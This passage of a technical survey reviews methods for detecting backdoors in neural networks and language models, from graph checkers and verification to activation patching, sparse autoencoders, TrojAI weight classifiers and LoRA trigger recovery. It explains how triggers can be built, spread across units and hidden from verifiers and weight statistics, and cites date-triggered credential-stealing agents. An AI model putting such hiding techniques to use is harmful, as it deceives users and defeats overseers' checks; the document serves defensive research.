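A value that depends only on user 3 has the label *(3, 3)*. Adding a value from user 5 gives *(3, 5)*, and the unequal numbers mean that two users' data have mixed. Weights start with *(+∞, −∞)*, which leaves any label it is combined with unchanged. The checker has a rule for each type of operation, and at the end it compares the labels on each user's output with that user's number. If they all match, the graph cannot leak data between users. This can rarely be proved for ordinary programs, because their control flow is much more complicated.

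Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of such leaks, found leaks in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The checker needs a rule for every operation in a graph and cannot handle graphs whose array sizes depend on the data.

All the leaks came from a legitimate operation that stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. To choose a scale, it uses the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so each user's result depends slightly on everyone else's. The checker correctly reports this flow but cannot determine whether someone intended it. TensorFlow's SavedModel format poses a similar problem because its graphs can contain operations that read and write files. Ali and Case found that two static scanners gave identical warnings for malicious and benign models that used such operations.

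The proof also covers only one property, for one set of input sizes. The face-recognition backdoor changes only the answer for the image that contains the trigger, so it would pass. Nobody can yet say what share of graph backdoors any method finds. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* notes that no mainstream benchmark has detailed labels for the malicious parts of graphs.

### Signatures, inventories and the weights

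A digital signature lets a user check that a file is the one its publisher released. *ShadowLogic* (2025) reports that the documentation for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX models, describes no built-in way to sign a graph or verify that it is intact. An inventory of the package could record each file's format and its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. That would show, for example, whether an application loaded the safetensors file or the old pickle file beside it. Both measures help against someone who alters a model after its release, but not against a publisher who planted the backdoor, because the signature will be valid and the hashes will match.

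A clean scan of the code, the serialised objects and the graph means only that the tools found no harmful operation of the kinds they can recognise. The scan does not test behaviour that the model has learned in its weights. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude weight backdoors from what PickleBall protects against. Microsoft likewise relies on malware scanning for tampered code and has developed a separate scanner for poisoned weights.

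The date-triggered agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained could pass every check in this section. A publisher could release one as a safetensors file with a standard architecture, and a scanner would correctly report that the file contains no code. Comparing its graph with a clean model's would not expose the trigger either. In one experiment in *(A)iSpy* (2026), the clean and attacked models had the same 49 operations in the same order, and both files were 42.65 MB.

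## Whether a learned trigger has a place in the network

A trigger in the weights must change the network's calculations somewhere, even though it has no `if` statement for a scanner to find. A network small enough to calculate by hand shows what that change can look like.

### A guard made of arithmetic

Many networks use the function ReLU(*z*), which returns *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that applies it is "on" for an input if its output is above zero. Suppose a network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and an attacker wants the payload to appear only for the pattern 1, 0, 1. Let

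*s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃*.

This sum, *s*, is 2 for the attacker's pattern and at most 1 for the other seven. The unit *g = ReLU(s − 1)* is therefore 1 on the trigger and 0 on everything else. If the next layer adds *10g* to the score of the attacker's chosen answer, and ordinary scores stay well below 10, the network outputs that answer whenever the trigger appears. An examiner who recorded every unit during ordinary tests would notice one that never turned on.

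The attacker can get the same result from two different units, *a = ReLU(s + 1)* and *b = ReLU(1 − s)*, because *a + b − 2* equals *g* for all eight inputs:

| Inputs | *s* | *g* | *a* | *b* | *a + b − 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 000, 011, 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 001, 100, 111 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 (trigger) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Neither *a* nor *b* is a guard. Unit *a* is on for seven of the eight inputs, and *b* is on for four. The trigger turns *a* on and leaves *b* off, but so do three ordinary inputs, so a record of which units were on would not distinguish the trigger from them. The attacker can split the units further, for instance by replacing *a* with ten units that each supply a tenth of its output. The network can use all of them for ordinary work too, and only a particular sum of their outputs marks the trigger.

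Each ReLU unit is a kind of branch, because it treats positive and negative values differently. Once it is fixed which units are on, the network reduces to one linear formula, much as a program becomes a straight sequence of instructions once every `if` has a known outcome. A network with *N* such units has up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns. For 300 units, 2ᴺ has 91 digits, although many of the patterns may never occur (with *a* and *b*, only three of the four do). Path explosion is therefore inherent in the network, and nothing distinguishes a branch that the trigger uses from the rest.

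### Proving that a network has no trigger

Neural network verification is the closest counterpart of symbolic execution. The examiner specifies a set of inputs and a property of the output, and the verifier tries to find an input that breaks the property or to prove that none exists.

Modern verifiers avoid checking most of the patterns by calculating bounds. If *x₂* is 1 and the other two inputs can be anything from 0 to 1, then *s − 1* is at most 0, so unit *g* must stay off and the verifier can ignore the branch where it is on. If all three inputs can vary, *s − 1* ranges from −2 to 1, so *g* could be on or off. The verifier then splits the problem in two and calculates tighter bounds for each half. The more units remain undecided, the more splitting it has to do.

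Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this approach has come. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place, with 3,108, went to a tool that its developers built in two months with Claude Code. These are some of the networks involved:

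| Network | Parameters | What the verifier must decide |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether changing some pixels, from one to all 150,528, can change the label |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Whether changing each colour value by up to 1/255 can change the label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Whether the advice is right for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
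| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Whether every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label |

Only 18 problems used the network with 138 million parameters, and the easiest changed a single pixel. The two vision transformers share their basic architecture with language models, so they are a better guide to them, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. The smaller of the credential-stealing agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as these vision transformers. In the sentence benchmark, a separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that model.

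Scale is only part of the problem. Many of these tasks concern small changes to one known input, whereas a trigger can be any phrase in any prompt. The examiner must also define the forbidden output in advance, which requires an oracle, as testing does.

A publisher could also make verification harder on purpose. One benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, turns a network into an equivalent one with more undecided units. Another, SAT ReLU, builds networks from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, so that a certain output is possible only if the formula has a solution. Both benchmarks are meant to test verifiers, but someone hiding a trigger could use the same techniques.

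In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) tested whether a single trigger could make a network give the attacker's label on every image in a set. Their networks classify handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the trigger can be any 3 × 3 patch, as long as the same patch appears in the same place on every image. For each of the 676 possible positions, the verifier calculates what values the nine pixels would need to produce the attacker's label on each image. A solver then looks for one patch that works on all the images. The requirement that one patch work on every image distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is a small change that an attacker tailors to one input to make a network misclassify it.

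Using up to 100 images per test, Pham and Sun proved that no such patch existed in 455 of 510 cases, where each case is one network and one target label. This test rules out only patches that work on every image, so a patch that works on 99 of 100 could still exist. To rule out imperfect triggers, they repeatedly tested a few images drawn at random. A patch that works on 90% of images will work on all five images in a random set about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so if one exists, the verifier can prove at most about 41% of such sets safe. A success rate clearly above that is strong statistical evidence that no such patch exists. This method worked for every label on three of six small networks, and for nine of ten labels on a fourth. A network with five hidden layers of 50 units took nearly six hours.

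In one honestly trained network, the method found patches for two labels that worked on at least 80% of images. Nobody had attacked the network, so these are natural trojans, but no sound verifier could certify it as free of triggers at that success rate. The result also covers only patches of the chosen size. Four years later, Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark that tests whether a network has a backdoor.

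### What neuron coverage measures

In 2017 a tool called DeepXplore adapted code coverage to neural networks. Its measure, neuron coverage, is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Neuron coverage would expose unit *g*, which stays off in every ordinary test. But in the version with *a* and *b*, the ordinary input (0, 0, 0) turns both units on, so that one test gives 100% coverage.

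Real networks can be just as easy to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% neuron coverage. Researchers have since proposed finer criteria. Some divide each unit's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach, and *NPC* (2022) proposes a counterpart of path coverage. *NPC* also notes that a coarse criterion can miss some of a network's decision logic, while a very fine one needs a huge number of inputs.

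There is little evidence that higher coverage means finding more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of different sets of test inputs with the number of faults each set revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of that number.

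*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) is more optimistic. It introduces a criterion called NLC, which measures how much the outputs of a layer's units vary, individually and together, and reports that NLC tracks a test set's ability to reveal faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) disputes both the criterion and the evaluation. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set tests at least as much. NLC avoids such drops by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same tests changed the score by up to 10.4%.

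*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage criteria on transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the criteria seem to respond mainly to novelty. They were better at measuring how varied a test set is.

Research in this area has mostly used adversarial examples as its faults, as Kim and colleagues note, so it offers little direct evidence about planted triggers. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) does target backdoors. Unlike plain coverage, it searches for a suspicious output, changing an input step by step while following the path of the units that contribute most to the output. In its worked example, a small digit classifier with a planted trigger for the label 9, this path matched that of real triggered images after 30 steps, and the network classified the input as a 9.

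### Following a planted trigger through a language model

Researchers who already know a trigger can trace its effect inside a model. A group at Inria, a French research institute, published three studies of this kind in 2026. They used Gaperon, a family of French and English language models with harmless triggers planted during pretraining. Three particular Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them switch to German.

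Gaperon models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block of units that processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position.

The main technique is activation patching. The researchers run the model with the real trigger and save its activations. They then run it with a fake or corrupted trigger, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts back towards French, that component carries information about the trigger.

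Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for a trigger in the attention heads of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by how much information about the trigger they carried, then ranked them again, using ordinary text without the trigger, by how much they reflected the text's language. The two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads, depending on the model and language, while chance would give almost none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger acts through components the model already uses for language.

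*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position. This work is spread out, as in the two-unit network. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.

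A language probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish French from English activations, recognises ordinary French text in every layer but classifies the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal must still be present in those layers, because corrupting the last position in any layer stops the switch to French. The MLP in the final layer turns the signal into French output and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

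The last position is the closest the study came to finding a location for the trigger, but it is not a guard, because everything the model uses to predict its next token has to pass through it. Corrupting it can also turn ordinary output into nonsense.

The two studies mostly describe different layers, so they disagree less than they may seem to. One finds the trigger in the model's language components, and the other finds that language probes miss it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads with the clearest overlap are in layers 27 and 30, while the probe fails most clearly in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues also agree that the final layer handles the trigger and natural French in the same way.

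They overstate their result, however, when they describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's direction for French, meaning that the signal has no component along that direction. By their own account, the direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is most hidden, so the failure of the probes is the firmer result. The studies also agree less about the late attention heads. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 84% of the effect to the final MLP and the attention in layer 17, which leaves little for the heads in layers 27 and 30. The studies used different fake triggers and scores, which may explain the disagreement.

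### Features that detect and features that control

In the two-unit network, neither unit alone marks the trigger, but the combination *a + b − 2* does. A sparse autoencoder can search for such combinations. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature turns on for a particular weighted combination of activations.

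In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. The best features separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text almost perfectly, with F1 scores of up to 1.0. To test whether these features control the behaviour, the team removed them from triggered prompts and added them to prompts without a trigger.

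In layer 15 of the larger model, removing selected features from the residual stream reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%. Adding one of these features produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. One feature from the autoencoder for the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but adding features from that autoencoder produced French on at most 1% of prompts, and removing them did not reduce the switching. These attention features resemble a log entry recording that a date check has passed, which helps an investigator but can be deleted without disabling the payload.

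The German trigger's effect was easier to suppress than to reproduce. Removing features from the same layer cut German output from 92% of triggered prompts to zero, but in most tests, adding a feature rarely produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data.

An examiner who didn't know the trigger would find it harder to get these results. In every run, the researchers selected features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. In the strongest runs, about 1% of the autoencoder's training data also contained triggered examples. Without those examples, the best F1 score in layer 15 was 82% for French and 91% for German, and in layer 26 the French score was only 17%.

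*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require knowing the trigger in advance. It searches for a phrase that makes the model answer harmful requests, then weakens the units whose responses change most when the phrase is present. Changing about 0.1% of the units cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average. Weakening a small set of units can therefore be enough to disable a backdoor, but this method can identify those units only after it has found a working trigger.

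### What a model's condition can depend on

A program can read the clock, count how many times it has run or look up the name of the machine. A language model's weights stay the same between requests, and a forward pass works only on the input it receives, so the model cannot respond to the year 2028 unless something in the input indicates the year. The credential-stealing agents got the date from their standing instructions. An agent could also run a command that prints the date, but the output would reach the model as more input text.

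A model is easier to examine than a program in one respect, because it has no undeclared inputs. An examiner who controls its input therefore controls everything the trigger can depend on. But the trigger can depend on the meaning of a text, and an examiner cannot list every possible meaning.

The closest counterpart to a time bomb is a model that reacts to signs of a later date. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to show a hidden behaviour when the prompt contained news headlines from after the models' training data ended. The prompt does not need to state a date. Ordinary tests before release are unlikely to trigger the behaviour because the headlines do not exist yet, though invented ones might work. Standard safety training removed these backdoors more easily than ones with a simple trigger phrase, at least in the fairly small models tested.

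A trigger that contains a date does not necessarily make a model compare dates. Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Current year: 2024" in two models with about 7 billion parameters, so that it would make them answer harmful requests. They then tried the phrase and parts of it on 50 such requests:

| Text added to the request | Success on Llama 2 | Success on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 (the planted trigger) | 66% | 58% |
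| Current year: 20 | 62% | 52% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

Removing the year made little difference in either model, given that each percentage comes from only 50 requests, so a tester who wrote "Current year: 2025" would probably also set off the payload. A trigger can be more selective, since the date-triggered agents of Pallakonda and colleagues rarely misbehaved without theirs.

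Li and colleagues conclude that a backdoor has more than one working trigger. Their data support this, as do Microsoft's tests of partial triggers. They also claim that the exact wording hardly matters, but the only alternatives they tried were fragments of the planted trigger, and short fragments often worked much worse. For another planted trigger, "BadMagic", success on Qwen2.5 fell from 50% with the whole word to 6% with "gic". The comparison also omits the success rate for requests without a trigger, so the models might have answered some of these requests anyway.

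Kulumba and colleagues tested Gaperon's three-word Latin trigger with the words in all six orders. Five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the exact reverse worked 70% of the time. When they shuffled the tokens across the words, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. An examiner would therefore need to find the right words, but could try them in almost any order.

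## Reading the weights without running the model

Unlike the researchers who traced triggers through Gaperon, an examiner who has just downloaded a model doesn't know which words to look for and may be reluctant to run it at all. For software, static analysis avoids both problems because it only reads the code. The closest equivalent for a model is to search its weights for signs of the training that installed the backdoor.

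### The TrojAI competitions

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The programme's test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

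TrojAI ran as a series of competitive rounds, each on a particular type of task. Research teams developed detectors on a set of labelled models, while NIST kept a second, "sequestered" set on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as software containers, and NIST ran them on virtual machines with no network connection, so teams could not inspect the test models by hand. They could still submit about twice a day and adjust their detectors after each score, so NIST held back a third set to check how closely they had tuned their detectors to the second. Later rounds provided fewer labelled models, in some cases just one clean and one poisoned.

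The main score eventually became AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A high AUC means some threshold separates the two groups well, but the examiner still has to find it.

### Separating clean weights from poisoned ones

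A backdoor has to change some weights enough for the trigger to outweigh everything else in the input. In an image classifier whose trigger works on any image, the trigger has to produce the attacker's label whatever the image shows. The final layer's weights for that label therefore often have an unusually large sum, which a simple outlier test can detect.

Most TrojAI teams looked for less obvious signs by training a classifier on labelled models. The simplest method calculates summary statistics for each layer, such as the minimum, mean, spread and overall size of its weights, and gives them to a standard classifier.

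A second method, from a team at SRI International, a research institute, uses classifiers that give the same answer whatever the order of the units in a layer. That order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections moves the numbers in the file without changing what the network computes. On a set of small malware detectors, a version that learned from the raw weights reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms. The raw-weight version also needed so much memory that a 24 GB graphics card could not handle ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights.

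The third method subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect's. It then picks out the 1,000 weights that best distinguish clean models from poisoned ones in the training set, and adds them up with learned coefficients. These are the AUC scores for all three, where the teams reported them:

| Round | Summary statistics | Order-independent classifier | Linear, reference subtracted | Linear, no reference | Best other detector |
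|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11: image recognition | – | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | 0.80 | – | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | – | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14: game-playing agents | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16: game-playing agents | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
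| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – | – |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | – | – | – | – |

A reference model helped most in rounds 10 and 15. It is useful when the models share an ancestor, because subtracting its weights then leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Models trained from random starting weights have no shared ancestor, and on four groups of these from a public competition in 2022, the linear method scored 0.54, 0.71, 1.00 and 0.44. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the scores to 0.87, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. But on the models from round 11, sorting lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80, because it discards the position of each weight. Third-party fine-tunes are usually easier to examine, because examiners can often download the base model too.

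Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets available, and significantly worse on large, complex ones. An attacker can spread a change over more weights in a large network, especially if its main task is easy and leaves much of its capacity unused. The scores by round are weak evidence that detection gets worse with size. The question-answering models of round 15 average roughly 570 MB and the object detectors of round 13 roughly 295 MB, yet summary statistics worked much better on the question-answering models. In a test that kept the dataset and trigger the same, detection did get worse as models grew, although the architectures also differed in other ways.

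The published scores for these methods cover only the rounds before those on large language models. By then, the programme's most successful approach was trigger inversion, which runs the suspect model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave. Weight classifiers also give an examiner little to act on, because they output a probability without identifying the trigger or the payload.

### Poisoned adapters

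Adapters should suit weight analysis well, because a LoRA adapter is already a weight delta and the examiner has nothing to subtract.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to classify adapters as clean or backdoored from their weights alone. They first built a collection of 13,300 adapters, covering several base models, attacks and adapter types. The detector was 99% accurate on adapters for classification tasks and 100% accurate on those for text generation. It also recognised backdoors from attacks missing from its training data, and worked on other adapter types and sizes without retraining. Its accuracy held up when the team altered adapters in five ways meant to fool it.

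*PEFTGuard* shows that a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples can find a difference, but gives little idea of what the difference is. A simpler detector, described in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), helps explain it. The detector reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, computed from the changes to the four attention matrices in a single late layer. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values measure how strong each pattern is. The team hypothesises that a backdoor concentrates the change in a few strong patterns because it links one trigger to one response.

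Suppose one adapter's change has the singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another's has 5, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 8, but the largest value makes up 25% of the total in the first and 62.5% in the second. Entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread, is 1.39 for the first and 1.07 for the second. The detector uses this share and the entropy, along with the largest singular value itself, the overall size of the change and a measure of how extreme its individual entries are. It calculates these five statistics for each of four matrices, which gives 20 statistics in total.

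Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted to a probability, to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each classifier then labelled another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters without error. The overall size of an adapter's change to the weights, used alone, distinguished them poorly, with an average AUC of about 0.6. The most informative statistic differed between base models, so each base model needs its own labelled collection of adapters.

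This perfect score is limited evidence of how well the detector would work on a public hub. The test adapters were new, but they were made with the same datasets, two kinds of trigger and training recipe as the ones used to fit the detector. The sample is also small. A detector with a false-alarm rate of almost 6% would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on 50 clean adapters. On a hub with 100,000 clean adapters, it would raise nearly 6,000 false alarms. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

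The team's most interesting result may be a side experiment on the payload. The poisoned adapters made a model output "HACKED". The team took the strongest pattern in one attention matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. For clean adapters, none of these tokens began with "HACK". When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the highest-ranked token beginning with "HACK" placed between fourth and fifth on average, but at 1% the list usually had no such token. An examiner could in principle read part of a payload this way, though the team already knew which word to look for.

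### From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether a weight statistic keeps working on a larger model. The paper's adapters turn a language model into a security filter that labels prompts as malicious or benign. The backdoor makes the filter pass any prompt that begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. On a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for the trigger to work every time in the first test.

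The statistic measures how unevenly an adapter changes the model. For each of the 196 matrices the adapter modifies, Lelle calculated the size of the change as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones (AUC 1.00). The calculation took less than a second per adapter.

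With a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.645. Lelle had four clean and 19 poisoned adapters at this size, so the statistic ranked 49 of the 76 clean-poisoned pairs correctly. None of the eight related statistics he tried exceeded an AUC of 0.70.

The random seed explains most of the fall. Every adapter trained with seed 1, clean or poisoned, scored lower than every adapter trained with seed 42. An examiner doesn't know the seed, so can't tell whether a high score comes from a backdoor or from chance. Some of the 19 poisoned adapters had only a weak backdoor, which makes the comparison with the smaller model a little unfair. But the three adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples responded to the trigger 96% of the time on average, and they had the same mean score as the clean adapters. Four clean adapters are too few to estimate the AUC precisely, but the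 clean and poisoned scores clearly overlap.

The statistic's threshold may not work for adapters of a different rank, which is the number of columns in *B*. At 1.5 billion parameters, Lelle also trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 32. Within each rank, the statistic again separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. But the threshold from rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An examiner can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and adjust the threshold, given a set of clean adapters of the same rank.

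Model size alone probably doesn't explain the drop to 0.645, since the near-perfect results in *PEFTGuard* include Llama models of at least 7 billion parameters. That detector learns directly from the weights of many labelled adapters, whereas Lelle reduced each adapter to one number. Together, these results suggest that simple summaries stop working as models grow, and that a detector needs many labelled adapters to replace them. Someone has to train the poisoned examples for each new base model and guess what real attackers will do.

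Lelle got better results at 7 billion parameters by running the adapters. He put various short phrases in front of malicious prompts and recorded which ones changed the label. A threshold from the smaller model then correctly classified all six poisoned adapters and the one clean adapter he tried. However, the phrases included references to other RFCs, which also set off the backdoor, and this made the poisoned adapters easier to detect.

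### Recovering a word of the trigger

None of these detectors can identify the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that identifies part of the trigger from the weights, without using examples of poisoned models.

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities, in prompts that often suggest an answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, a model normally answers Lima, but it agrees with Quito if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" with correct answers, so a method cannot succeed just by noticing an unusual prefix. Khilar kept the embedding table fixed during fine-tuning. This table holds each token's initial list of numbers, and earlier methods had looked for triggers there.

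If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the matrices that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it more than others. For each token *k* in the vocabulary and each layer *l*, Khilar calculates a salience score:

*σ*ₗ*(k)* = the average of *‖ΔW x*ₗ*(k)‖* over the matrices that read the layer's input.

Here *ΔW* is the weight delta between the suspect and a clean fine-tune of the same base model, *x*ₗ*(k)* is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches layer *l*, and *‖·‖* is the length of the result. To get *x*ₗ*(k)*, Khilar runs the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. The examiner needs to do this only once, using a base model they already trust, and never runs the suspect.

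For example, suppose *ΔW* has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). Multiplying it by a token's vector (1, 0) gives (0, 0), which has length 0, so fine-tuning did not change the matrix's output for that token. A token with the vector (0, 1) gives (3, 4), which has length 5.

Ranking tokens by this score does not work. When Khilar compared the scores from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. Any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to change the same directions most, and tokens that lie along those directions score highly whether or not there is a backdoor. The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high compared with its usual score in clean models:

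*z*ₗ*(k) = (σ*ₗ*(k) − μ*ₗ*(k)) / s*ₗ*(k)*,

where *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the token's salience across pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models, which make ten pairs, are enough, and they need not perform the same task as the suspect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a salience of 5.0 in the suspect model, and that its salience in clean models has a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its *z* is 0.5. If "ledger" has a salience of 2.0 in the suspect, with a clean-model mean of 1.0 and standard deviation of 0.1, its *z* is 10, so standardising moves it ahead of "the". In a test on three backdoors, the standardised score recovered all three triggers, while the raw score recovered none. Difuzer's detector for Android apps similarly judges each guard by comparing it with ordinary guards.

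Finally, the method takes each token's highest *z* across the early layers and discards tokens that contain non-letter characters or have fewer than three letters. It returns the remaining token with the highest *z*. The model's tokeniser splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, and the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the scoring procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. An answer counted as correct only if the top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens. The method succeeded on all eight ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and all six in GPT-2-medium, two small models with quite different architectures. It also succeeded on all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the total because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

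The 14 backdoors use only six phrases, each trained with two or three random seeds, and all six phrases consist of two uncommon words and a colon. Even if the runs were independent, a method that worked 80% of the time would succeed on all 14 about 4% of the time. Still, a method is very unlikely to pick the one right token out of about 50,000 by chance.

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. An examiner compares the suspect model's highest *z* with the highest seen in clean models. In that test, this flagged every backdoor, but also two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. When Khilar first rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the method still caught every backdoor and no longer flagged the two clean models.

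There is little evidence yet that any of this works on models people use. The largest model in the main results has about half a billion parameters, and the task is artificial, with the trigger on one training example in eight. In an early experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raw salience ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size. Lelle's results give reason to doubt that a weight statistic will work unchanged on larger models. An attacker who knows how the statistic works can also hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

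### How this compares with a code scanner

When TriggerScope flags the navigation app for soldiers, it reports the date comparison, the branch that depends on it and the server request inside that branch. An analyst can disable the logic bomb by deleting the branch. Khilar's method reports only the word "ledger". It does not identify the payload, and the examiner still has to work out the rest of the trigger phrase, which may be difficult because the model learned to answer honestly after "Safety ledger:".

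The method also does not locate the guard. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97%. The weights that reveal the trigger are therefore a trace of the training, and other weights can carry out the behaviour without them. The method can also return a correct trigger from a model that is no longer dangerous. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned its trigger as the top candidate.

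Lelle found a similar mismatch inside his adapters. Poisoning enlarged the changes to one group of matrices, the gate projections, more than any other. But replacing their output in four neighbouring layers with activations from a clean model cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10% at best, while doing the same for another group, the down projections, cut it to 3%. The matrices that change most are therefore not necessarily the ones an examiner should repair.

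A recovered token can still be useful. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the token from every prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, and the models answered ordinary questions just as well. In an earlier set of models, one round of further training on clean data, a common remedy, left the rate at 99%.

In its current form, the method is poorly suited to detecting time bombs. It discards every candidate that contains a digit, so it would never report a trigger that consisted only of a year. A model that reacts to news from after its training might also have no single trigger token to find.

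## Working backwards from behaviour to the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the model's behaviour, not from its weights as Khilar's method does. The examiner picks a suspicious output and searches for an input that causes it, much as a constraint solver looks for an input that reaches a suspicious line of code. Unlike a solver, an inversion method cannot prove that no such input exists, so there may still be a trigger if the search fails.

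### The smallest change that forces an answer

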